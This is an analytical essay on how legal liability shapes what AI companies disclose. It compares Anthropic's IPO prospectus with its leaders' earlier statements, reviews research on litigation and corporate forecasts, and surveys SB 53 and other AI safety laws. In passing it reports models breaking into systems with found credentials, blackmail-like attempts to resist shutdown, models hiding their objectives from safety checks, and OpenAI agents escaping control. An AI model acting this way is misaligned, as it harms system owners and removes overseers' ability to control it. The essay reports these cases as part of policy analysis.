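| Extinction | AI "could kill all humans" | Loss of control and "catastrophic damage" | People inside and outside Anthropic are concerned about "existential risks" |
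| Probability | Above 10% within a decade (Hubinger) | A swarm might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | None in the sentence on existential risk |
| Alignment | No plan yet for superintelligence | Outside evaluators should help assess it | Anthropic may become less able to measure it |
| What to give up | Many staff want to slow down (Marks) | Speed, if others slow down too | Speed, if others slow down too (as Mowshowitz reads it) |
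| Past incidents | Models from several developers hacked real companies | The Hugging Face attack, and "less severe" incidents at Anthropic | Break-ins by four Anthropic models, and behavior resembling blackmail |

The prospectus mentions the possible end of humanity in a carefully worded sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security.

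This sentence is about what people worry about. Hubinger's post is enough to make it true, and it would be just as true if the real chance of extinction were one in a million, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of the danger is close to 1. The condition at the end could also lead someone who reads only this sentence to assume that appropriate safeguards exist and that Anthropic has them. Hubinger had written that the company didn't yet have a plan for superintelligence.

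Anthropic was more direct in other parts of the filing. It warned in its own voice of "a risk" that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". It also wrote that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Because that claim describes what the company's own products can already do, it is more useful to a listener than a report of other people's concerns.

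Anthropic's leaders have given probabilities outside the prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the warning alongside Amodei's estimates, which range from 10% to 25%. Under the Omnicare ruling, the company could have included such a figure as a sincere opinion. But doing so would have raised questions about how the company reached the number and whether anyone inside had written down a higher one.

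Investors also have little use for a probability of extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would wipe out every other investment too, so the risk gives them no reason to prefer another company's shares. They would learn more from the probability of a smaller disaster that left Anthropic facing lawsuits or a government-ordered shutdown while its competitors kept operating.

The prospectus is more candid than the essay about whether anyone can tell if a model is aligned. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The models also write a large and growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

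In its August risk report, Anthropic was confident it would notice severe, pervasive misalignment. The two statements are compatible if the decline has not yet begun. If it had already begun by October, the word "may" would expose the company to the same kind of claim Peloton faced over its inventory warning.

*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes another admission from the prospectus, that the company "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until afterwards. This matters for Amodei's plan because a company can't easily limit its speed if it measures that speed late. The admission strengthens his argument for bringing in outside evaluators, but his essay states the problem much less plainly than the prospectus does.

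The essay and the prospectus take the same position on whether Anthropic would slow down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic will admit the evaluators but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Amodei had already taken that position in September, when he wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The heavier liability for statements in a prospectus doesn't seem to have changed the company's position on this point.

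The two texts are harder to reconcile on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei wrote in the essay that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz describes it as the core business plan in the prospectus, where Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. A company can honestly consider something both dangerous and necessary, but few readers of the essay would have guessed that Anthropic's business depended on something Amodei was suggesting it might have to forgo.

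In his November essay, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus, the company played down its willingness to make such sacrifices. Anthropic has a motive to play it down, because shareholders may worry about the same sacrifices that impress legislators. Investors still need to know about this willingness, since the pause in general releases that Amodei announced in the same essay could reduce the company's sales.

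The prospectus has the most detail on past incidents. In September, Amodei discussed the attack by OpenAI's agents at some length but covered Anthropic's own incidents in a single sentence about the industry. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also disclosed that AI models, its own among them, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.

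The courts' treatment of hypothetical warnings gives a company good reason to disclose when a risk has already materialized. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as a careful lawyer would after reading the Peloton ruling. But the company had already published accounts of four break-ins by mid-September, so most of the prospectus's information on this subject was probably already public.

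Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is consistent with its August explanation, but it sounds much more comforting than saying the models were willing to cause harm to complete those tasks.

### Readers who found it extreme and readers who found it mild

Most reporters were struck by the extent of the warnings. Mills called them the "wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the disclosures as "unusually exhaustive". The risk factors took up 69,800 of the filing's about 240,000 words, or 29%.

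Length is a poor measure of candor, though. Companies have good reason to make these sections long, because omitting a warning can lead to a lawsuit, while adding one does them almost no harm. Axios compared the word counts of several technology companies' filings. Meta used 15,600 words to describe its risks, while Quantinuum used 50,400, even though it builds quantum computers, which are not generally seen as a threat to humanity.

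SpaceX, which owns xAI, also filed for a share sale in 2026. Its risk factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages, while Anthropic's filled 93 of 335, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. That is at most 15% of SpaceX's document and 28% of Anthropic's. But SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites, so the page count is weak evidence of how it treated AI. Comparing what the two companies wrote about losing control of AI would be a better test. Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), so SpaceX also had to decide how much of its leader's view to tell investors.

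Mowshowitz reached the opposite conclusion from most reporters. He found that existential risk appeared only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treated alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot".

The reporters and Mowshowitz can both be right because they compared the filing with different things. It is extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Hubinger and Marks had written in September. The second comparison is more useful for judging what people at Anthropic believe. The warnings are unusual for a prospectus partly because the business is unusual, and any honest AI company's filing would look alarming next to a social network's.

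Some readers had stopped taking such warnings seriously. When Reuters reported the planned warning in late September, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) responded with "Yawn" and put the risk to humanity at 0%. In the same post, he called OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 over safety a good sign. He is only one reader, but his reaction is reasonable for anyone who has heard the same warning many times and seldom seen a company give up a product because of it.

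Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company counted harms only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks, which includes cases such as a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm and a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying too heavily on software. He found that the prospectus mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of skills. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to everyone else.

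This criticism applies to prospectuses in general, but the omission could be large. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so even a perfect account of their risk would leave out two-thirds of the harm. Insurance might not cover the rest. Anthropic warned in the filing that no single insurer, and potentially not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

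Chakravorti also noticed that Anthropic listed its own candor as a risk, telling investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Seventeen days later, four nonprofit groups quoted Amodei's 25% estimate against the company in their California lawsuit. The State of AI had predicted in September that such candor was "about to acquire a price".

### How much of the difference is due to liability

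The law may not explain the gap between Hubinger's post and the prospectus, because the speakers also differed. Hubinger called his estimate a personal one, and a safety researcher may be more worried than the company's leaders, or at least freer to say so. The same gap could have appeared if the company had been writing a press release that carried no legal risk.

Amodei provides a closer comparison because he was responsible for both texts. He wrote the essay, and US law requires a company's chief executive to sign its registration statement. But the essay was for legislators and competitors, while the registration statement was for investors, and he had help with it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's own lawyers and lawyers from two outside firms, Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields.

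The legal difference was also smaller than it looks. Rule 10b-5 already covered what Anthropic told its private investors. US law also restricts how a company can promote itself while it prepares a share sale, so from June its lawyers presumably had reason to look closely at anything it planned to publish.

Anthropic submitted its first draft three months before Coxon resigned, and Reuters reported the warning about existential risks three weeks after he did, so it is unclear when the company added the warning. If it was in the June draft, Anthropic chose to include it before its staff caused a public uproar. If the company added it in September, it may have felt it had to, because Hubinger, its head of alignment science, had just described the danger to millions of people and leaving it out would have been hard to defend. The SEC normally makes companies publish their confidential drafts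 before they start marketing the shares, so anyone can check which version first included the warning.

Either way, Anthropic is an unusual case. It had built its reputation on warning about AI, so it would have looked strange if it had stopped when it sold shares. The same law might lead a company whose leaders usually play down the danger to add warnings they had never given in public, and listeners would learn much more from those.

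The most directly comparable statements are about Anthropic's safeguards, because the company made both, less than two months apart. In September, its spokesperson said that the safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. In October, the company told investors that they "are incomplete", might be outdated and had already failed to stop some people. Both statements can be true, since even the best safeguards available may have gaps. But a customer deciding whether to trust Anthropic's models would have learned far more from the second, because almost any AI company would claim the first.

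## What changes in liability rules did to company disclosures

The threat of a lawsuit could make executives more accurate or make them say less. Accounting researchers have found some evidence by comparing what companies disclosed before and after changes in US law. Since 1989, Congress, the courts and many states have made it harder or easier to sue over how companies treat and inform investors.

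Most of these studies count earnings forecasts, which companies issue by choice. A legal change can affect how many forecasts companies issue, how specific they are and how accurate they are, and any of these can change without the others. A company that replaces "strong growth" with "sales of $500 million" has made its forecast more specific, but not necessarily more accurate.

### The safe harbor of 1995

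Among 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies, more forecast their earnings and sales after Congress created the safe harbor for forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001, *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*). The increase was greatest at the companies most likely to be sued, as one would expect if the law caused it.

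Johnson and colleagues found no significant change in the size of forecast errors or in how far they leaned towards optimism. Investors therefore got more forecasts of about the same quality.

The law applied to all listed companies at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. The late 1990s were also a boom for technology companies, and those most at risk of a lawsuit may have had the most good news to forecast. Two and a half years after the law passed, Rosen concluded in a legal review that the safe harbor had "wholly failed" to bring more forward-looking disclosure. He thought it mostly repeated protections judges had already created. Both findings could be right if the law made little difference to companies that investors rarely sued.

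The 1995 law also seems to have changed which companies investors sued. In *Do the Merits Matter More?*, Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007) found that after the law, but not before, insiders' share sales explained which suits alleged insider trading, and the study's accounting measures predicted how suits ended. Unusual insider sales, however, predicted outcomes only before the law. Overall, the researchers concluded that the law had discouraged frivolous suits.

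Lawsuits discourage lying in particular, rather than all forecasts, only if companies that lie are sued more often than honest ones. Suppose a suit costs a company $40 million, and investors sue 8% of companies that make honest forecasts and 10% of those that lie. The expected legal cost is then $3.2 million for an honest forecast and $4 million for a lie, a difference of $0.8 million. If a reform cuts the rates to 2% and 8%, the expected costs fall to $0.8 million and $3.2 million, and the difference triples to $2.4 million. Honest companies then have much less reason to stay quiet. Lying also becomes a little cheaper, but its expected cost is now four times that of an honest forecast.

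### Fewer lawsuits and fewer forecasts

A court ruling that also reduced the risk of lawsuits had the opposite effect on the number of forecasts. In a 1999 case involving the computer maker Silicon Graphics, the Ninth Circuit required investors to allege facts strongly suggesting that executives had been deliberately reckless, while other circuits required only ordinary recklessness. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), the number of class actions then fell 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than elsewhere.

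*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit with 467 similar ones elsewhere in the country, over the four years before the ruling and the four years after it. Before the ruling, the two groups were about equally likely to issue at least one earnings forecast a year. Afterward, the Ninth Circuit companies were about 6% less likely to do so. Three years later, they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for the others. The decline was concentrated in forecasts of bad news.

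Those years included the collapse of the dot-com boom, which hit California's technology companies hard, and matching similar companies may not have removed all of its influence. But the collapse can't easily explain why Ninth Circuit companies became more likely to issue forecasts after the U.S. Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007 that made them easier to sue. Houston and colleagues also found that companies in Nevada issued fewer forecasts after a 2001 change in state law reduced their risk of being sued.

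Other researchers studied a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that stopped investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in US courts. The American Accounting Association reports that companies with more of their trading abroad cut back their forecasts more. Four separate legal changes therefore suggest that the amount of forecasting companies do rises and falls with how easily investors can sue.

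### Lawsuits over speaking and over silence

Companies disclosed more after the safe harbor and less after the Silicon Graphics ruling, even though both made it harder for investors to win lawsuits. A likely reason is that the safe harbor protected companies only when they made forecasts, while the ruling also protected companies that withheld bad news.

A company that withholds bad news can be sued over its half-truths when the news comes out and the share price drops. Skinner argued in 1994 that managers therefore release bad news early to avoid lawsuits. If he was right, making all lawsuits less likely gives managers less reason to release bad news early.

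Suppose again that a suit costs $40 million. A company with bad news has a 15% chance of being sued if it waits and a 10% chance if it warns investors early, so warning saves it an expected $2 million. But warning loses it $1.5 million in sales, so its net gain is $0.5 million. Another company has good news and would gain $3 million by publishing an optimistic forecast. It has a 10% chance of being sued if it publishes and no chance if it doesn't. Publishing therefore adds an expected legal cost of $4 million, for a net loss of $1 million. The table shows how two changes in the law would affect both companies.

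| Change in the law | Gain from warning about bad news | Gain from forecasting good news |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$0.5 million | −$1 million |
| Halve the risk of a suit over speaking | +$2.5 million | +$1 million |
| Halve the risk of every suit | −$0.5 million | +$1 million |

In the second row, which resembles the safe harbor, both companies now speak. In the third, which resembles the Silicon Graphics ruling, the company with bad news stops speaking. This matches the fall in bad-news forecasts that Houston and colleagues found. The example also predicts more good news after the ruling, but any increase was evidently too small to stop the total from falling.

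The numbers are invented, but they show why there is no single answer to whether liability silences companies or disciplines them. Liability for speaking discourages both kinds of forecast, while liability for hiding bad news encourages warnings. Most real changes in the law affect both types of liability at once.

### A disputed experiment with state laws

Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder to bring derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. The new laws required shareholders to ask the board of directors before suing. Boards usually refuse, since the suits tend to name most of their members, and judges usually accept the refusal.

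*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) compared companies incorporated in states that had passed these laws with companies incorporated in states that hadn't. Because companies often operate outside their state of incorporation, the study could also adjust for local economic conditions. After a law passed, the average company issued about 29% more earnings forecasts. The section of the annual report in which managers discuss results became 7% longer, and voluntary filings about current events rose by 8%.

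Managers used their new freedom to issue more forecasts of both good and bad news, and the two rose by similar amounts. Forecasts that turned out too high and those that turned out too low also rose by similar amounts, and forecasts became more precise. The increases occurred mainly at companies with a high risk of derivative suits and in industries where results were hard to predict, which suggests that those companies had kept quiet for fear of being wrong. Bourveau and colleagues also describe a 2009 finding by Rogers and Van Buskirk that companies disclosed less after being sued, even over statements they had made in good faith.

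However, the laws may not have reduced lawsuits. Bourveau and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that derivative suits fell by a third. In *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) examined suits between 1996 and 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on them. They also found no evidence that the laws affected voluntary disclosure.

If Donelson and colleagues are right about the lawsuits, reduced liability can't explain the extra disclosure unless managers mistakenly believed their liability had fallen. Good data on earnings forecasts began only in 1998, so the forecast result rests on five states, including Hawaii, Rhode Island and South Dakota. Another change affecting companies incorporated in those states could have produced it. Despite its careful design, the study is therefore weak evidence that liability makes companies disclose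 less.

### Clearer reports and less cautious accounts

Changes in liability rules can also affect how clearly companies write, which a count of forecasts doesn't capture. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that Ninth Circuit companies' financial disclosures became significantly easier to read after the Silicon Graphics ruling, compared with those of other companies. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Bogging Down Investors*, studied the same ruling and describe hard-to-read reports as an unintended consequence of litigation risk. A company that fears a lawsuit has reason to add qualifications to every claim, which makes the claims harder for readers to find.

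The same ruling seems to have made companies' accounts less conservative, meaning less inclined to record losses sooner than gains. *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that this tendency weakened in the Ninth Circuit once lawsuits became harder to bring. Together with the fall in bad-news forecasts, this suggests that investors heard about problems later.

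The table lists what researchers found after each change. None of the results shows that companies' forecasts became less accurate when liability fell, but several show that companies said less about bad news or recorded it later.

| Legal change | Effect on the risk of lawsuits | How much companies said | Quality of what they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor, 1995 | Lower for forecasts | More forecasts | Errors about the same |
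| Silicon Graphics ruling, 1999 | Lower | Fewer forecasts, especially of bad news | Easier to read, less cautious accounts |
| Supreme Court ruling, 2007 | Higher in the Ninth Circuit | More forecasts | Not covered by the forecast counts |
| Supreme Court ruling, 2010 | Lower for companies with shares traded abroad | Fewer forecasts | Not covered by the forecast counts |
| State laws on derivative suits | Disputed | More, or no change | More precise, or no change |

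### Forecasts in blank-check mergers

The studies above mostly concern established companies forecasting their earnings. Blank-check mergers show what young companies do when they have a lot to gain from an ambitious forecast and believe the law protects them. A blank-check company, also called a special purpose acquisition company or SPAC, sells shares to the public before it has any business. It then looks for a private company to merge with, and the merger makes that company publicly traded without an IPO of its own.

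The safe harbor excludes IPOs, and companies going public that way in the US rarely publish forecasts. Companies merging with SPACs generally assumed that the safe harbor covered them, although a senior SEC official questioned this in 2021. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that 80% of the mergers came with at least one financial projection, and that the average projection extended nearly four years ahead.

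Companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts that could be checked, and the share fell for forecasts further into the future. On average, they predicted that revenue would grow by 116% a year, while companies that had recently held IPOs grew by 41% a year. The average five-year growth forecast would have put a company in the top 3% of those recent IPO companies.

A larger study suggests that the typical forecast was much less extreme than these averages. Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, collected 480 mergers announced between 2010 and June 2022. Where they could compare a forecast for the first year after the merger with the result, the median forecast was 5% too high, but a minority of very large misses pulled the average up to 119% too high. Among the 25% of companies that predicted the fastest growth, forecasts were 387% too high on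 average. Those companies had averaged less than $5 million in revenue the year before, so there was little past performance to compare the forecasts with.

The forecasts also appealed most to the investors least equipped to judge them. Dambra and colleagues found that individual investors bought more shares when a company predicted faster growth, while professional investors showed no consistent response. Over the following year, shares in the companies that predicted the fastest growth did 61 percentage points worse than shares in similar companies, while shares in the companies that predicted the slowest growth did 19 points worse.

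Investors sued 28% of the companies with the fastest predicted growth over allegedly false or misleading statements, compared with 9% of those with the slowest, even though they had much less time to sue the first group. Dambra and colleagues take this as evidence that the safe harbor wasn't the "license to lie" its critics feared. But a company that is sued may still win, and investors sue more when they lose more money. The study doesn't show that the companies paid much money because of their forecasts, or that the prospect of being sued made anyone more careful.

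The safe harbor may have made the SPAC forecasts possible, but the companies' motives better explain why they were so high. The companies made long forecasts when they needed investors to approve a deal, and the people who set up the SPAC typically earned their large stake only if the deal closed. After merging, the companies could generally still use the safe harbor, as other listed companies do, yet only 38% gave any forecast in the next year, and those that did looked about seven months ahead on average. Blankespoor and colleagues also cite a review of 22 studies of IPO forecasts in 11 countries, and most of the studies found the forecasts too optimistic.

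### The SEC removes the protection

On January 24, 2024, the SEC voted three to two for new rules on blank-check companies (Gibson Dunn, 2024). The rules removed the safe harbor for projections in mergers with these companies, to match the treatment of IPOs (DLA Piper, 2024). Companies must also disclose who prepared a projection, why, and on what assumptions, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Relating to SPACs, Shell Companies and Projections*. These disclosures could help investors even if companies keep making ambitious forecasts, because investors can spot an implausible assumption years before the forecast fails.

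The best estimate of the rule's effects comes from a model rather than from what companies did afterward. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026), the finance professor Yuchi Yao describes a study of 709 investor calls about SPAC mergers. About 12% of the sentences in the calls were about the future, and most of those were specific. In 2021, for example, the electric car maker Polestar gave launch years for three planned models, and its production timetable proved too optimistic for two of them.

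Yao then simulated the going-public decisions of 6,592 private companies under the old and new rules. Making SPAC mergers subject to the same liability as IPOs prevented 115 weak deals, which saved less sophisticated investors about $50 million per deal, or $5.75 billion in total. But the change also made it harder for good companies to raise money, and reduced the value of private companies by $9.8 billion.

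These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how investors read forecasts, and they count only gains and losses to investors and companies. The same calculation for a claim about AI safety would have to include people who never bought a share, who benefit from a company's easier access to capital only if it produces something useful to them. Yao suggests making companies disclose their main assumptions and what could go wrong, rather than discouraging projections.

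### What happens to the warnings

A 2007 paper by Nelson and Pritchard, also titled *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, examined the warnings that companies attach to forecasts to qualify for the safe harbor. Companies facing a greater risk of lawsuits wrote more of these warnings, changed them more from year to year and made them more readable. These results are compatible with the finding that fear of lawsuits makes reports harder to read, because the law rewards clear warnings but gives companies no similar reason to write clearly elsewhere.

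Nelson and Pritchard also found that companies added warnings when the risk of lawsuits rose but didn't remove them when it fell. Over time, old warnings could make new ones hard to find. Suppose a company adds two warnings a year, never deletes any, and each danger lasts two years. After ten years its filing contains 20 warnings, but only four describe current dangers. A reader can find two of those four by comparing the filing with the previous year's. Investors will be able to make that comparison for Anthropic once it starts updating the warnings in its prospectus.

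The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has complained that risk factors are "written by lawyers for lawyers", as Foley & Lardner report. He has suggested a central list of general risks that companies wouldn't have to repeat. Companies told the SEC that their risk sections had grown because they deter opportunistic lawsuits, not because shareholders find them useful, according to Bloomberg Government. The companies were asking for more legal protection at the time, so they had a reason to say this. A 2020 change to the disclosure rules, meant to shorten the sections, had little effect on most companies, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes*.

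Even so, risk factors contain information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risk described more risks and gave more space to the kinds that affected them most. They also found that share prices and trading reflected this information. In 2016, Hope, Hu and Lu measured the specificity of companies' risk factors by counting names, places, dates and amounts of money relative to the length of the text. When risk factors were more specific, investors reacted more strongly to the annual report and analysts were better able to judge the company's risks. The details in a long list of warnings can therefore be worth reading even if most of the list is padding.

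Optimistic wording carries a legal risk. Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman found in 2011 that companies facing shareholder suits had written more optimistic earnings announcements than other companies in similar circumstances, and that the plaintiffs targeted their more optimistic statements. This risk could lead executives to sound less cheerful while disclosing the same facts. A listener who judges a company by its tone would then mistake the change in wording for greater caution.

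### Why earnings are an easier case than safety

Investors can usually check an earnings forecast against audited results within a year. If the forecast was badly wrong, the share price may drop the day the results come out, which gives investors both evidence and a reason to sue. Managers deciding how much to disclose can therefore expect people to find out soon whether they were right.

Three years of quarterly forecasts are also enough for investors to detect a manager's strong bias. If an unbiased manager's forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, at least 11 out of 12 would be too high only about 0.3% of the time. An AI executive's claim that a safeguard would stop a serious attack is harder to check, because the company may replace the safeguard before anyone attempts such an attack.

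A penalty deters less when the chance of being caught is lower. If investors discover nine out of ten misleading earnings forecasts but only one in ten misleading safety claims, the same penalty gives executives a ninth as much reason to avoid making the misleading safety claim. Raising the penalty could compensate, but it would also frighten honest executives whose safeguards might fail for reasons they couldn't have foreseen. We can learn little about that trade-off from the studies of earnings forecasts, because such forecasts are unusually easy to check.

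Forecasts made in blank-check mergers are a closer parallel to claims about future AI safety. Like many of those claims, they covered several years, came from companies with little history and helped those companies raise money. The companies eventually had to report their revenue, so researchers could calculate that the forecasts were 119% too high on average. No company has to publish an equivalent figure for safety, so researchers might never detect an equally exaggerated safety forecast this way.

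## Whether liability for false AI safety statements would make them more informative

Securities law covers a false statement about AI safety only if it matters to people who buy or sell shares. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, makes some false statements about AI safety illegal no matter who hears them.

### What existing laws prohibit

SB 53 bars the developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may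 not mislead anyone about whether they do.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Falsely telling parents that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would fall outside this ban.

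An executive who knowingly exaggerated a catastrophic danger to advertise a model's power would break the law, as would one who hid the danger.

SB 53 exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone isn't enough. That makes the law stricter than Rule 10b-5, under which an honest but careless executive usually isn't liable.

The penalties are much weaker. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them, only large developers have to pay, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

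Legislators had considered a tougher version of the bill. To satisfy opponents, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Pao and colleagues note that the act explicitly prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements in what they report to regulators. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later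 ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she announced that amendments would lower these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

Connecticut's SB 5 could make it easier to prove what a company's leaders knew. It requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of what employees have reported internally about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues point out that if an executive reassures investors and a disaster follows, investors could use those summaries to argue that the executive knew the reassurance was false.

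The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. The grounds include intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A false reassurance in an interview probably wouldn't qualify, because the executive would be addressing the public, not the Commission.

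### Enforcement so far

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

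OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

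OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting its framework, which SB 53 lets developers do at any time if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law calls for companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and this case does involve allegedly false statements. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments they couldn't break out of. According to the complaint, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack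 only when Hugging Face told it days later.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit. A spokesperson quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

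The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business statements that are likely to deceive the public. It doesn't require proof of intent to deceive, and it isn't limited to catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the state would have had to show that OpenAI's claims about its test environments were about preventing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither.

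California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued, plus any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that maximum, 400 violations by one entity would add up to the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

The investigation has already produced information missing from OpenAI's public statements. California Attorney General Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give details of every incident it knows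 about, so even a subpoena may not reveal everything.

In June, Florida brought a broader suit over ChatGPT that includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By contrast, the penalties in SB 53 apply only to the developer, so an executive can benefit from a false statement while the company pays the penalty.

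### When a penalty deters a lie

A company that cares only about money will avoid a lie if the penalty it expects to pay is greater than what it expects to gain:

chance that the lie comes to light × chance of proving it × penalty > gain from lying

Suppose 25% of false safety statements come to light, and the attorney general can prove 40% of those cases. A company that lies then has a 10% chance of paying a penalty, so SB 53's $1 million maximum deters only lies worth less than $100,000 to the company. A single contract with a large business customer can be worth much more than that.

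The table shows the largest gain each penalty would deter at different chances of having to pay it. The last row is for Section 11, which makes companies liable for false statements in the registration statement for a share sale. That row assumes a company sells $81.3 billion of shares and a false statement costs the buyers 10% of their money.

| Penalty | 1% chance of paying | 10% chance | 50% chance |
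|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $10 million (SB 53 before the cut) | $100,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| $1.5 billion (EU, with $50 billion in revenue) | $15 million | $150 million | $750 million |
| $8.1 billion (Section 11) | $81 million | $810 million | $4.1 billion |

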